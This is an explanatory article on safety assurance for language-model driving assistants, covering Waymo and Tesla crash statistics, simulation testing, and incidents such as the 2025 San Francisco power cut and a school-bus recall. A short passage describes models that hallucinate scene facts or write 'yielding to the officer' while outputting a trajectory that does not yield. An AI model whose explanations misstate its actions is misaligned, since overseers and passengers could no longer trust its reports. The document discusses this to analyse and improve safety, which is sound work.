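# Safety assurance of language-model assistants in autonomous driving

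## What a language-model driving assistant is and what safety assurance means

A language-model driving assistant is a system built on a language model that talks with the people in a car, interprets the road scene, advises the driving software, or drives the car itself. Safety assurance means using argument and evidence to justify the claim that such a system is acceptably safe.

Researchers began using language models in driving because of weaknesses in earlier software. Engineers used to build that software from separate components that detected objects, predicted how they would move, and planned a path, in that order. A mistake in one component could affect every later one. Researchers then turned to end-to-end models, which are single neural networks that turn sensor data directly into a path. These avoid the chain of components, but the survey *Vision-Language-Action Models for Autonomous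 Driving* (Hu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes them as hard to interpret and fragile in rare situations. A language model can at least put reasons into words, and it has learned from far more than driving data.

To respond well to a police officer waving traffic through a red light, a car has to notice the person, recognise an officer and not a pedestrian hailing a friend, read the gesture and work out which lane it is for. Then it has to follow the gesture instead of the light, while watching for a driver on the cross street who hasn't noticed the officer. Waymo, the robotaxi company, has long worked on this. Digital Trends' *Waymo's self-driving prototypes recognize hand signals* describes a test car in Tempe, Arizona, that reached an intersection with dead traffic lights and followed an officer's signals to stop and go. A later encounter went less smoothly. In *TikTok user @johnnyromano3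 captures moment Waymo robotaxi is confused by traffic cop*, a Waymo spokesperson says the car pulled aside, made a multi-point turn and left the blocked lane within 90 seconds of meeting the officer. Waymo teaches its cars officers' hand signals, so its engineers had anticipated this situation.

### Four roles, four kinds of harm

How much a model's mistake about the officer matters depends on what the model's output can reach.

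A cabin assistant, such as Google's Gemini in Waymo's cars, chats with passengers, answers questions about the trip and perhaps adjusts the temperature, but it has no part in the driving. If it tells a passenger that the car is waiting for a red light when an officer is holding traffic, the passenger is misinformed but the car's movement doesn't change. A wrong answer can still cause harm, because a passenger who is told that the car has parked when it hasn't may open a door into traffic.

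An explainer or adviser speaks to a driver or remote operator who can control the car. *LMAD* (2025) shows how training can produce such a system. In one of its two training set-ups, the researchers froze the driving part of the model and trained only the part that produces language, so the text could improve or get worse without changing the planned path. The text can cause harm only if a person believes it and acts on it, for example if a driver hears "the officer is waving you on" and accelerates.

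In this arrangement, a vision-language model (VLM), which takes images and text and answers in text, studies the scene and passes a decision or a hint to a conventional planner, the software that computes the car's path. Hu and colleagues call this "slow thinking + fast execution", and *Commit2Drive* (2026) lists Senna and DriveVLM as examples. The planner can reject advice that is physically impossible or that would hit something it has detected, but it has much less protection against advice that is feasible and wrong. For example, if a traffic officer is waving the cross street through and the VLM reports the opposite, the empty intersection will look drivable to the planner until the cross traffic arrives.

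In the remaining role, the model drives the car. A vision-language-action model (VLA) takes in images and text and outputs an action, in this case a trajectory, which is the car's planned positions over the next few seconds. Alpamayo, a driving model that gives reasons for its path, is an example. If the model misreads a gesture, the error directly affects the car's motion unless a separate component stops it.

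One system can fill several roles, and each role then needs its own evidence. A VLA that also explains its actions to passengers may drive well but explain badly. *Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026), a survey, distinguishes between language that developers use in training, language that takes part in planning, and language that explains an action afterwards. A model in the first group may have learned from written descriptions but produce no language while driving.

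### From camera image to answer or trajectory

Hu and colleagues write the general form of a VLA as a = H(F(x)), where x is the full input, F is the VLM, and H is the "action head" that produces the action a.

The input x usually includes pictures from six to eight cameras around the car, its current speed and steering angle, and some text, such as "turn left at the next intersection". Many systems add lidar, which measures distances with laser light. A vision encoder cuts each picture into small patches and turns every patch into a list of numbers. A bridge network then converts those lists into the form that the language model uses for tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The officer's raised arm therefore becomes a few tokens in the same sequence as the instruction to turn left.

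From that sequence the language model computes a probability for every token that could come next. The software picks one, adds it to the sequence and repeats the step. The probability of a whole answer is therefore a product of many small choices:

P(w₁, …, wₙ | x) = P(w₁ | x) × P(w₂ | w₁, x) × … × P(wₙ | w₁, …, wₙ₋₁, x)

Each token depends on the input and on everything the model has already written. If the model begins with "The officer is signalling us to", the rest of the answer depends on that opening, even if it is wrong.

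For a VLM the process ends there, with an answer in text. A VLA needs a trajectory, commonly a list of points (x₁, y₁), (x₂, y₂) and so on, each giving where the car should be at a set moment. Six points at half-second intervals would cover three seconds. Hu and colleagues distinguish four ways to get them:

- The model writes the action out as text or as special action tokens, one after another.
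- A small additional network reads the model's internal state and computes the numbers directly, which is called regression.
- The system draws up a set of drivable candidate paths, scores them and takes the best.
- A generative head starts from random noise and refines it step by step into a path.

Slides by Waymo's Vincent Vanhoucke present trajectories as sentences in a new language whose "words" are small movements, and describe a model with an architecture close to that of a large language model. Such a model predicts motion the way a chatbot predicts text, but it doesn't use English, so it can't generate an English explanation of why it braked.

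Two runs on the same scene can differ because of chance in these steps. If the model gives "proceed" a probability of 0.7 and "wait" 0.3, software that samples from those probabilities will wait in about three runs out of ten. Always taking the most likely token removes this source of variation, and a regression head doesn't sample tokens at all. A generative head that starts from fresh noise can produce a different path each time. *AutoE2E* (2026) deliberately avoids this variation with a driving model that has no language component and no sampling, so the same input yields the same path. Even then, the images differ each time a car approaches a real intersection, and a small difference in the light may change a close decision.

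A model that mishandles the officer in one run out of twenty will pass a single test 95% of the time and ten independent tests in a row about 60% of the time (0.95¹⁰ ≈ 0.60).

### Who has to watch the road

The usual scale for automated driving comes from *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021), standard J3016 of the engineering association SAE International. The scale sorts driving features by how they divide the work between person and machine.

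| Level | What the system does while switched on | Who watches the road | Who copes when the system can't go on |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Warnings or momentary help at most | Driver | Driver |
| 1 | Steering or speed, one of the two | Driver | Driver |
| 2 | Steering and speed together | Driver | Driver |
| 3 | All the driving, under limited conditions | System | A person who takes over on request |
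| 4 | All the driving, under limited conditions | System | System |
| 5 | All the driving, wherever a human could manage | System | System |

The main division is between Levels 2 and 3. Newly Possible's *Driving Automation Definitions* describes the levels below it this way: "If you're expected to pay attention, you're still driving". *If Waymo cars are Level 4 automation...* (Božović, 2026) uses Waymo's cars as the example of Level 4.

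The levels describe how the human and the system divide the driving, not how well either does it. A Level 2 driver who stares at a phone is still the driver by SAE International's definitions, and a bad Level 4 system is still Level 4. Systems that only inform or warn fall outside the scale, so a cabin assistant or an explainer has no level of its own. The consequences of an assistant's error depend on the level of the car it is in. When a VLA misreads the officer at Level 2, an attentive driver can brake. At Level 4, the passengers have no duty to intervene and may have no pedals. A false sentence from an explainer, however, can be more dangerous at Level 2, where the driver may act on it, than at Level 4, where a passenger can only read it.

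Level 4 cars sometimes get human help. In remote assistance, a person elsewhere gives the car information or advice while the car keeps driving itself. If that person steers or brakes, it is called remote driving. In one of SAE International's examples, a car stops for an object in its lane that looks too large to drive over. A remote assistant looks through the cameras, sees an empty bag and tells the car to proceed. If the remote assistant had relied on a description written by a language model, the safety of that instruction would depend partly on the model.

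### The terms of a safety argument

A claim that a system is safe must specify the conditions it covers. The operational design domain (ODD) is the set of conditions the system was built for, such as roads, weather, speeds and time of day. SAE International gives the example of a vehicle that works only on one military base, in daylight, at up to 25 miles per hour. A commercial ODD can be much larger. Waymo filed a statement and map of its ODD with California's utilities regulator after the state's Department of Motor Vehicles approved it on November 21, 2025.

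A car can meet the officer well inside such a boundary, with a correct map and good weather, and still have trouble. SAE International gives the example of a Level 3 feature for freeway traffic jams that encounters emergency workers rerouting cars to an exit and prompts the person in the driver's seat to take over. A Level 4 car cannot rely on a person to take over, so it must handle the scene or bring itself to a safe stop.

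Situations like this make up the long tail, the many kinds of event that are each very rare but together common enough to matter. If, for illustration, there were 10,000 kinds and each occurred once in 10 million miles, a car would meet one of them every 1,000 miles on average. Engineers can add tests for officers, then for officers at broken lights, then for officers with torches at night, but no list made beforehand can include every situation that might arise in an open world.

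A hazard is a condition or behaviour that could lead to harm. The officer scene has at least two: the car may enter the intersection when the officer means it to stop, or stand still when the officer is trying to clear a path for an ambulance. Risk combines how bad the harm would be with how likely it is. A hazard analysis searches for hazards systematically and rates them. *Safety Case Patterns for VLA-based driving systems* (Yu, Ishikawa and colleagues, 2026) applies one to a VLA and adds a third rating, controllability, which is whether someone could still prevent the harm once things start to go wrong. With a driverless car, that person is usually outside the vehicle, such as the officer, who might jump back. Yu and colleagues also point to hazards that come from language itself, such as a passenger telling the car to reverse when someone is behind it.

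A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. The British government's consultation *Automated vehicles* (2026) describes its parts as "claims, arguments and evidence". In the officer example, the main claim might be that the car responds safely to people directing traffic anywhere in its ODD. The argument would split this into smaller claims: the car detects the person, tells an officer from a bystander in a bright vest, reads the gesture, checks that the way is clear and stops if it is unsure. Each smaller claim needs its own evidence, and a gap in that evidence weakens the main claim.

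"Acceptably" allows for some things to go wrong. The British consultation calls zero collisions unrealistic and proposes as its benchmark a careful and competent human driver, a higher bar than the average driver. The global rules that a UN forum adopted in June 2026 likewise require manufacturers to show that a system poses no unreasonable risk, according to UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026). The safety argument continues after the cars go on sale. Sidley's *A new global milestone for autonomous vehicles* (2026), a law firm's summary of the draft rules, notes that makers must keep monitoring their cars and use what they learn to revise their account of the hazards.

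Much of the evidence comes from two kinds of test. An open-loop test runs the model on recorded driving and compares its output with, for example, the path the human driver took. The model's output doesn't affect what happens next. If its path creeps forward while the officer's palm is up, the officer in the recording doesn't react, the next frame shows the car where the human driver had kept it, and the test records an error of about a metre. In a closed-loop test, the model drives and the surroundings respond, usually in a simulator. The same error now puts the car in the crossing lane, a truck swerves, and the model has to respond. This is much closer to real driving, provided the simulated officer and truck behave like real ones. Open-loop tests are cheaper and easier to repeat, and *AutoE2E* notes that end-to-end research developed largely around one of them, which uses a collection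 of recorded drives named nuScenes.

### The hope and the worry

The case for putting language models in cars rests mostly on the long tail of rare driving situations. A driving dataset may contain only a handful of examples of police officers overruling traffic lights, but a VLM's training text and images include many officers, with explanations of what they do and why people obey them. *VLAD* (2025), which joins a VLM to an existing end-to-end driving system, cites this "extensive world knowledge" and such models' ability to handle requests they have never seen. If that ability carries over to driving, a car might respond sensibly to a situation its engineers did not anticipate.

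It might also give a fluent but wrong answer. *Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving* warns that language models may invent facts about the scene, give reasons that are of no use for driving, and add delay. At 50 kilometres per hour, a car covers about 14 metres in each second the model takes to respond. Invented facts are harder to deal with than delay, because a hallucination, a statement that the model's input does not support, sounds as confident as a correct description. A model can report that an officer is waving because the camera shows it or because officers in intersections usually wave, and the sentence will be the same in both cases. A confidence score helps only if it is well calibrated, so that, for example, about nine in ten of the answers marked as 90% certain are correct.

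A good explanation is therefore weak evidence of good driving. The same survey argues that developers should judge a VLA by whether language leads to safer plans and better recovery from trouble, rather than by how plausible its sentences are. A model's actions may also contradict its text. For example, it may write "yielding to the officer" but output a trajectory that doesn't yield. *AutoE2E* calls the match between a model's written reasoning and its action "a check the VLA literature mostly assumes rather than runs".

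## Waymo's and Tesla's mileage: how much driving proves how much safety

A record of miles driven without harm is the most direct evidence that a driverless car is safe. How much it proves depends on its length and on how often human drivers would have crashed over the same distance. Tesla's robotaxi service, for example, had a short, clean early record.

### What a clean record can prove

On an earnings call in July 2026, Tesla's AI chief, Ashok Elluswamy, said the company's robotaxis had driven more than 380,000 unsupervised miles (Compton, 2026, *Tesla touts 380,000 unsupervised robotaxi miles with ‘zero notable incidents’*). Unsupervised miles are driven with no safety monitor in the car.

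Suppose incidents happen independently of one another, at a constant average rate of r per mile. The number of incidents in n miles then follows the Poisson distribution, the usual model for counts of rare events, and the chance of having none is

P(0) = e^(−rn)

The higher the true rate, the luckier a clean record would have to be. The 95% upper limit is the rate at which that luck would have only a 5% chance:

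e^(−rn) = 0.05, so r = −ln(0.05) / n ≈ 3/n

For Tesla, 3/380,000 comes to one incident per 127,000 miles. The record gives good reason to think the true rate is no worse than that, but human drivers already do better. Waymo's safety data page gives a 2022 US rate of 3.3 vehicles in police-reported crashes per million miles, or one per 300,000 miles. Over 380,000 miles, an average driver would expect about 1.25 such crashes and would have none about 29% of the time. Tesla's mileage is therefore too low to distinguish a very safe car from an ordinary driver.

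This comparison also assumes that a "notable" incident is roughly one that the police would record. By February 2026, Tesla had reported 14 robotaxi crashes to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road safety regulator, according to CBS News' *Tesla robotaxis involved in 14 crashes since launching in Austin, Texas*. Two of the crashes caused minor injuries, and the five most recent damaged property but hurt nobody. Tesla began its service with supervised rides, so these crashes don't contradict Elluswamy, but they show how many crashes a company could exclude by not calling them "notable". A count of zero notable incidents means little unless the company defines "notable" before it starts counting.

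Tesla's record has grown quickly since then. The company announced its millionth unsupervised mile on September 3 (Dow, 2026, *Tesla announces Robotaxi has driven 1 million unsupervised miles*) and released its first robotaxi safety report in October. DoNews' *特斯拉发布无人驾驶网约车首份安全报告* (2026), a short Chinese news item, gives the total as 4.99 million kilometres, about 3.1 million miles, with no injuries or airbag deployments. By Tesla's comparison with police data, human drivers would have had nine injury crashes and four crashes with airbag deployments over that distance.

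These categories give a much stronger result. Human drivers would have had nine injury crashes on average, and at that rate the chance of seeing none is about 1 in 8,000. The upper limit is three crashes, so the data support a rate no higher than a third of the human one. For airbag deployments, the limit is also three, but human drivers would have had only four, so the data support a reduction of only a quarter or more. In general, a record with no events starts to be evidence of a rate below the human one once human drivers would have had about three such events.

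The comparison still depends on how accurate the human crash rate is. Tesla says it estimates the US average rate of minor collisions from the ratio of minor to major collisions among its own manually driven cars, and acknowledges that adjusting data can introduce bias. In *Tesla FSD and Robotxis Become Less Safe Than Humans*, the critical newsletter Motorhead (2026) interprets NHTSA's latest crash reports as showing that robotaxi crashes rose faster than miles driven. Both accounts can be true if the additional crashes caused no injuries or airbag deployments.

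On December 2, Tesla announced 10 million autonomous miles but, as Kothari notes in *Tesla Robotaxis Have Surpassed 10 Million Autonomous Miles*, didn't make clear whether that total includes supervised driving. Nobody outside the company therefore knows what mileage to use for n in the formula.

### How many miles it takes to count deaths

In 2016 Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock, of the research organisation RAND, applied the same reasoning to deaths. Human drivers in the United States were then causing 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles, the figure that *The Problem with Test Driving Autonomous Vehicles* gives in its account of their calculation. To show with 95% confidence that a driverless fleet does no worse, the fleet would have to drive

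n ≈ 3 / (1.09 per 100 million miles) ≈ 275 million miles

without a single death. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would need about twelve and a half years. If one death occurs along the way, the upper limit rises from 3/n to about 4.7/n and the distance to about 435 million miles, even if that death was bad luck.

Showing that a fleet is somewhat better than human drivers can take far longer, because the two rates being compared are close together. Kalra and Paddock's *Driving to Safety* puts the top of the range at hundreds of billions of miles, and concludes that test-driving alone cannot provide enough evidence about deaths and injuries before a company releases its cars. RAND's *With Driverless Cars, How Safe Is Safe Enough?* (2016) says it may not be possible to measure safety accurately until a great many of the cars are already on the road.

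Waymo's cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver by the end of June 2026. *Musk declares Tesla Robotaxi win over Waymo* (Lambert, 2026) puts their average that spring at 3.9 million miles a week. Tesla's cars drove 558,000 miles in their best week. At those rates, a new 275-million-mile test would take Waymo about 16 months and Tesla more than nine years. Waymo says it has not yet driven enough miles for a statistically significant comparison of deaths alone, so it counts deaths together with serious injuries.

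### Waymo's comparison with human drivers

Injuries and airbag deployments are common enough to compare Waymo's rates with human drivers' now. Waymo takes its own crashes from the reports that NHTSA requires of every operator of automated vehicles. It calculates the human rate from police-reported crashes and miles driven in the same areas, counting only passenger vehicles and excluding freeways, where its cars have driven too little. It then weights the human rate towards the districts where its cars drive most, because some districts are more dangerous than others. It also raises the human rate of injury crashes, on the assumption that 32% are never reported to the police.

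Waymo also counts crashed vehicles, rather than crashes, for both its own cars and the human drivers it compares them with. If two human drivers each cover 100 miles and then hit each other, there has been one crash in 200 miles, but each driver has crashed once in 100. A Waymo car that hits someone after 100 miles has the same crash rate as each of them, but counting human crashes instead of crashed vehicles would make it look twice as bad.

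The table gives approximate counts calculated from Waymo's published rates and reductions. The intervals treat the human benchmark as exact and reflect only random variation in Waymo's own count.

| Outcome | Waymo crashes | Expected at the human rate | Reduction | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 3 | 58 | 95% | 85–99% |
| Any reported injury | 183 | 1,024 | 82% | 79–85% |
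| Airbag deployment in any vehicle | 80 | 437 | 82% | 77–85% |
| Airbag deployment in the Waymo car | 13 | 288 | 95% | 92–98% |

The headline figure in Carscoops' *Waymo Says Its Cars Are Involved In 95% Fewer Serious Crashes* (2026) therefore rests on about three crashes. That is enough to show a large reduction but not to estimate its size precisely, since one crash more or fewer would change the figure by nearly two percentage points.

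Results for single cities are less certain still. In Atlanta, Waymo has had no serious-injury crash in 8.6 million miles. Human drivers would average about 1.9 such crashes over that distance, and would have none about 15% of the time. An earlier Waymo update covered 5.4 million miles in Atlanta, over which human drivers would average only 1.2. The evidence from Los Angeles is much stronger, because Waymo has had no serious-injury crash there either, over a distance in which human drivers would average about ten.

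The improvement also varies by type of crash. Waymo had 96% fewer injury crashes between vehicles at intersections but only 48% fewer rear-end injury crashes. The totals include crashes regardless of fault, so many of the rear-end crashes may have been human drivers hitting a Waymo from behind, which better driving by the robotaxi can only partly prevent.

David Zipper of the MIT Mobility Initiative, quoted in Fortune (2026), wrote that we don't yet know whether a robotaxi trip is more or less likely to end in a crash than an equivalent trip with a human driver. Matching trips is hard. Waymo matches places but not times of day, because its source for human mileage gives only annual averages. This matters because crash rates are higher late at night. The benchmark also includes drunk drivers, distracted drivers and people in old cars, so the careful and competent driver of the British proposals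 would be a harder standard to beat.

Waymo concedes that no perfect comparison exists. It says the benchmark includes bad drivers because it measures the effect on traffic as it is now, and because nobody has the mileage figures to calculate a crash rate for sober, attentive drivers alone. It does cite a study of insurance claims over 25 million miles, by the insurer Swiss Re with Waymo, which separately compared Waymo's cars with recent car models and found 86% fewer claims for property damage and 90% fewer for bodily injury.

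Another objection is that robotaxis often travel empty, so there are fewer people in them to hurt. Waymo replies that airbags deploy whether or not anyone is aboard, and that airbag crashes fell by about as much as injury crashes, which seems to answer the objection. The adjustment for unreported crashes doesn't explain the result either. Without it, the human injury rate falls from 3.77 to about 2.6 per million miles, and Waymo's rate of 0.67 is still about 74% lower.

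Waymo's fleet has had far fewer injury crashes per mile than human drivers on ordinary city streets in the places where it operates, and none of these objections is big enough to explain the difference. The figures don't cover freeways or snow, and they exclude crashes in which nothing touched the Waymo car, even if its behaviour helped to cause them. Police data also leave out untouched vehicles, so the comparison is fair, but it can miss harm caused by a car that stops in a bad place.

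### Why a good average leaves the long tail open

An overall crash rate is a weighted sum. If situations of kind i occur pᵢ times per mile and lead to a crash with probability cᵢ, the rate is

r = p₁c₁ + p₂c₂ + p₃c₃ + …

A very rare kind of situation adds little to the overall crash rate, even if the car always fails at it. A situation that arises once in 100 million miles and always ends in a serious injury would add 0.01 serious crashes per million miles. That would roughly double Waymo's rate of 0.01, but leave it about 90% below the human benchmark of 0.21. In 271 million miles, the fleet would have met the situation two or three times, or possibly never.

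One such kind would be tolerable, but the long tail probably contains a huge number of them. Engineers can at least estimate how often new kinds will appear.

The method, known as Good-Turing estimation, is surprisingly simple. Sort N observed events into kinds and count the kinds that occurred exactly once. Call that number N₁. Then

P(the next event is of an unseen kind) ≈ N₁ / N

To see why, suppose we remove one event from the collection. The remaining events include no other of its kind only if that kind occurred once, which is true for N₁ of the N events. The next event to arrive is in much the same position as the removed one, so the chance that it is of a new kind is about N₁/N.

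In an invented example, engineers log 1,000 unusual events and find that 60 kinds, such as a horse on a slip road or a film crew directing traffic, appear just once. The estimated chance that the next unusual event is of a new kind is 60/1,000, or 6%. If a car meets one unusual event per 1,000 miles, a fleet driving 3.9 million miles a week meets 3,900 of them, and about 234 belong to kinds that aren't in the log.

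More driving lowers the chance that an event is of a new kind, but slowly when there are very many rare kinds. Suppose the number of known kinds grows with the square root of the number of events. A log 100 times as long then has ten times as many kinds that appear only once, and the chance of a new kind falls only tenfold, to 0.6%. The same fleet would still encounter about 23 new kinds every week.

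The estimate depends on how finely the engineers sort situations into kinds, such as whether they count an officer with a torch separately from an officer without one. A new kind isn't necessarily dangerous, since a car can drive correctly past a horse without ever having seen one. Waymo argues that its cars now regularly meet many challenging situations, such as pedestrians stepping out from behind parked cars, and that its crash rates couldn't be so low if the cars handled these badly. This is a good argument about challenges that are common across a fleet, but it doesn't show much about situations too rare to affect the crash rate.

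### When old miles stop counting

All of these calculations assume that the future resembles the past, an assumption that driverless fleets constantly break. The reliability researcher Lorenzo Strigini, quoted in *Autonomous Vehicle Safety* (Jones, 2025), says Kalra and Paddock's argument assumes "invariance in a system and the way it is used".

Software changes most often, and Waymo pools the miles from all its releases because splitting them would leave too few for firm conclusions. Recent miles dominate the total, which makes the pooled rate more representative of current software. By Lambert's figures, 50.7 million of the 271.3 million miles came from the second quarter of 2026 alone. But a pooled rate may still hide a release that made driving less safe. Showing that a new release has a lower serious-injury rate than human drivers would take about 14 million miles without a serious-injury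 crash, which Waymo drives in less than four weeks. Waymo would change the software again before it drove the roughly 270 million such miles needed to show that the release is no worse than earlier ones, whose rate is three serious-injury crashes in that distance.

Mileage in one city is also weaker evidence of safety in another. Waymo's benchmark for human drivers is 0.10 serious-injury crashes per million miles in Phoenix and 0.39 in San Francisco, about four times as high. Waymo's results have held up well in the cities it has added, but none of its cities so far gets much snow.

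The Poisson calculation also assumes that incidents are independent, which is a problem for larger fleets. Human drivers mostly make their mistakes separately, but a thousand cars running the same software can all make the same mistake on the same evening, for example during a power cut. Such a failure is hard to predict from a long record of ordinary evenings.

Waymo doesn't claim that its mileage settles these questions. It uses tests and a safety case to decide whether a release is safe enough before deployment, and uses the crash comparison as a check afterward.

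### Making rare events common in simulation

Many of those tests take place in simulators, where engineers can make rare events common and then correct for the change. Statisticians call this importance sampling.

Let x be one complete simulated situation, p(x) its probability in real traffic, and I(x) a marker that equals 1 if the car crashes and 0 if it doesn't. Engineers draw N situations from a different distribution, q, which contains far more danger, and calculate

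estimated crash probability = (1/N) × Σ I(xᵢ) × p(xᵢ) / q(xᵢ)

The ratio p/q reduces the weight of each crash by as much as the engineers inflated its frequency.

Suppose a violent lane change occurs in one real trip in a million, and the simulator puts it into one run in ten. Each crash that follows gets a weight of 0.000001/0.1, or 0.00001. If 10,000 runs produce 1,000 of these lane changes and 50 crashes, the estimated crash rate is 50 × 0.00001 / 10,000. That is one crash in 20 million trips. Ordinary simulation would need about a billion runs to produce 50 crashes.

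The hard part is choosing q. If the simulated traffic is aggressive in the wrong way, most of the crashes are ones that would hardly ever happen, while a plausible danger appears once with a weight so large that it distorts the estimate. In *Dense reinforcement learning for safety validation of autonomous vehicles*, Feng, Sun and colleagues (2023) used reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error from rewards, to train the surrounding traffic to find good moments for a dangerous manoeuvre. Almost every moment of normal driving is harmless and gives the program no information about crashes, so they cut those moments from the training data and joined the critical ones together. The trained traffic behaves normally most of the time and occasionally cuts in or brakes hard, with known probabilities, so the weights still correct the estimate. Feng and colleagues tested a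 real car on test tracks among simulated vehicles and reported evaluation 1,000 to 100,000 times faster than ordinary driving.

In Waymo's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026), Srikanth Thirumalai calls open-loop simulation insufficient and closed-loop simulation critical. Waymo simulates tens of billions of miles, far more than people could review, so it built an automated judge called the Waymo Critic. It checks both simulated and real driving for illegal, unsafe or uncomfortable behavior, and engineers handle the most complex cases.

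A separate critic is better than having the driving software check its own decisions, but its value depends on how many bad manoeuvres it misses. A low miss rate on familiar mistakes is weak evidence that it will catch unfamiliar ones. If Waymo trained the critic and the driver on similar data, both may misread the same gesture in the same way.

Simulation has also let Waymo study fatal crashes without waiting for its own cars to be in them. Waymo reconstructed fatal crashes between human drivers in Chandler, Arizona, and put its software in the place of each driver. The software avoided every crash when it replaced the driver who had started it, and 82% when it replaced the driver who had to respond. These results are impressive, but crashes caused by people include hardly any of the mistakes that only software would make.

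Every simulator has this limit in some form. If its designers gave a situation no chance of occurring, that situation adds nothing to the estimated risk, and the result doesn't reveal the gap. If they set its frequency ten times too low, its contribution to the estimate is also ten times too low, however many runs they make. Waymo accepts in its post that finding every edge case on the road is impossible, and offers simulation as a way to discover some early. Simulation can do that by combining known elements in new ways, such as a familiar kind of truck on a familiar road in fog. It is much worse at covering elements nobody thought of, or people whose reactions nobody has recorded. A vision-language model is also harder to test this way because it may interpret a generated image of an officer differently from a photograph of one.

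### A model that the car seldom consults

A language model may influence very few of the miles in a safety record. Thirumalai's example of where vision-language models help is an officer giving hand signals at a collision site, and most trips include nothing like that. Suppose a car consults such a model three times per 1,000 miles, and one answer in 100,000 leads to a serious crash. The model then causes 0.03 serious crashes per million miles. That would raise Waymo's rate from about 0.01 to 0.04, but the fleet would still have about 80% fewer serious crashes per mile than human drivers. A fleet can therefore have a good overall record even if the model causes three-quarters of its serious crashes.

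The zero-event bound works for such a model if n counts its decisions instead of miles. At three decisions per 1,000 miles, Tesla's 380,000 miles would include only 1,140 decisions, and if none caused harm, the upper limit would be one harmful answer in 380. Lowering that limit to one in 100,000 would take 300,000 decisions without harm, which means 100 million miles with an unchanged model, or about six months of driving by Waymo's whole fleet. The developer would also have to log every consultation, including those that did not change the car's path.

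Engineers can collect decisions faster by running the model on recorded scenes and having people check its answers. This measures how often the model is wrong, but not what would have happened next. The scenes also have to resemble those in which the car will use the model, which come mostly from the long tail. In the invented log above, 6% of unusual events were of a kind nobody had seen before. If the car uses the model only for unusual events, about 6% of the model's decisions will involve new kinds of events, even though these occur in only a tiny fraction of the car's miles.

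## Robotaxis in unforeseen situations: a power cut, school buses and flooded roads

Crash rates leave out incidents in which a robotaxi blocks an ambulance or passes a loading school bus without hitting anything. The recall filings, federal investigations and city hearings that follow often show what the software had detected and why the car moved or stayed still.

### The power cut in San Francisco

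On December 20, 2025, a fire at a substation cut the power to nearly a third of San Francisco, and traffic lights went dark along major roads. Waymo's software treats a dark signal as a four-way stop, where drivers take turns, and occasionally asks remote staff to confirm that it should go. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) reports that the company's cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day. But the requests arrived faster than staff could answer them, and cars waiting for replies added to the congestion.

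Just over 800 Waymos entered the affected area between noon and 11 p.m., and the company's data list 1,593 stoppages there, or about two per car, according to The Voice of San Francisco. Wang (2026) reports in *San Francisco leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during December power outage* that the count includes only stops of two minutes or more. The county's transportation authority, SFCTA, counts at least 63 cars that people had to retrieve by hand and at least three that directly hindered emergency services. Stalled cars delayed an ambulance by 40 minutes and blocked firefighters on their way to two fires, including the one at the substation.

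City staff called Waymo's hotline for first responders 31 times, and one caller was on hold for 53 minutes. Mayor Daniel Lurie phoned Waymo's chief executive and asked for the cars to be taken off the streets immediately, according to Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025). Waymo suspended its service, and its staff later told the city that they hadn't done so sooner because their protocol was to get riders to their destinations.

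Waymo's remote assistants give advice and don't steer. Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) reports that about 70 are on duty worldwide at any time. They oversaw some 3,000 cars, or about 43 each, according to Axios' *Senator calls for federal oversight of remote helpers for autonomous vehicles* (2026). That many assistants are plenty if requests are rare. But suppose, for illustration, that each request takes two minutes, so that 70 assistants can answer 35 a minute. If 40 arrive each minute, the backlog grows by five a minute. After an hour, 300 cars are waiting, and the next car to need help will wait almost nine minutes. A faster network wouldn't help, because connecting takes a fraction of a second.

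In Fortune (2025), Philip Koopman, an expert on self-driving safety at Carnegie Mellon University, calls the episode an "operational management failure" rather than an apparent software failure in the cars. Waymo's fix still included a software change. The company can now notify the whole fleet that a region has lost power, so that cars can cross dark intersections without requesting human confirmation. Waymo had introduced the confirmation checks as a precaution when its fleet was smaller. Removing them shortens the queue of requests, but the cars then cross without a human check.

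### One cause, many cars

The mileage calculations treat each car's failures as separate events. Suppose that 800 cars are out each evening and each car gets stuck on one evening in 1,000. If the failures are independent, an average of 0.8 cars get stuck per evening, and the chance of ten or more getting stuck on the same evening is about one in 70 million. Now suppose instead that all 800 get stuck together whenever the power fails, which happens on one evening in 1,000. The average per evening and the failure rate per mile are the same as before, but about once every three years the city has 800 stuck cars.

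Weaker links between cars matter too. If n cars each get stuck with probability p, and the correlation between any two of them is ρ, the number of stuck cars has variance

n × p × (1 − p) × [1 + (n − 1)ρ]

With 800 cars and a correlation of only 0.01, the bracketed term is about nine. The standard deviation, or typical swing around the average, is the square root of the variance, so it is about three times what it would be if the cars were independent. A company that bases its remote staffing on ordinary evenings will have too few people when many cars need help at once.

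Stuck robotaxis can also block each other, as Bryant Walker Smith, a legal scholar writing for Stanford's Center for Internet and Society, noticed in the pictures from December 20. Clearing such a jam may require moving particular cars first, which is difficult if the software and the remote staff treat each car as independent.

For failures of this kind, the relevant sample size is the number of large disruptions a fleet has been through, which stays small however many miles the cars drive.

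### School buses

American drivers must generally stop for a school bus with its red lights flashing and stop arm out. On September 22, 2025, a Waymo in Atlanta drove around one. NHTSA's *Investigation* PE25013, the notice that opened the federal inquiry, describes the car passing near students getting off on one side of the bus and then passing the stop arm on the other. NHTSA reasoned that Waymo's fleet, which was driving two million miles a week, had probably done something similar before.

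Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) explains the cause. Waymo's software includes features that keep a car from holding up priority vehicles, such as public buses and school buses. A release dated August 20 changed how the software predicts what other road users will do. After that, a car that had detected a school bus and correctly stopped for it could calculate that it was in the bus's way, give priority to clearing the road, and drive on.

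Between November 5 and 17 Waymo installed a correction in all 3,067 affected cars, and in December it filed a recall. It knew of 12 citations in about seven weeks and no collisions. That is roughly one citation every four days, so by the formula for clean records, two weeks without any would have been good evidence that the rate had fallen. But bus cameras in Austin, Texas, continued to record violations after the recall, Education Week (2026) reports. In November 2026 NHTSA opened a new inquiry into whether the correction had worked. Most of the reported incidents happened after Waymo had finished installing it, according to The Machine Record's *NHTSA opened a recall query*.

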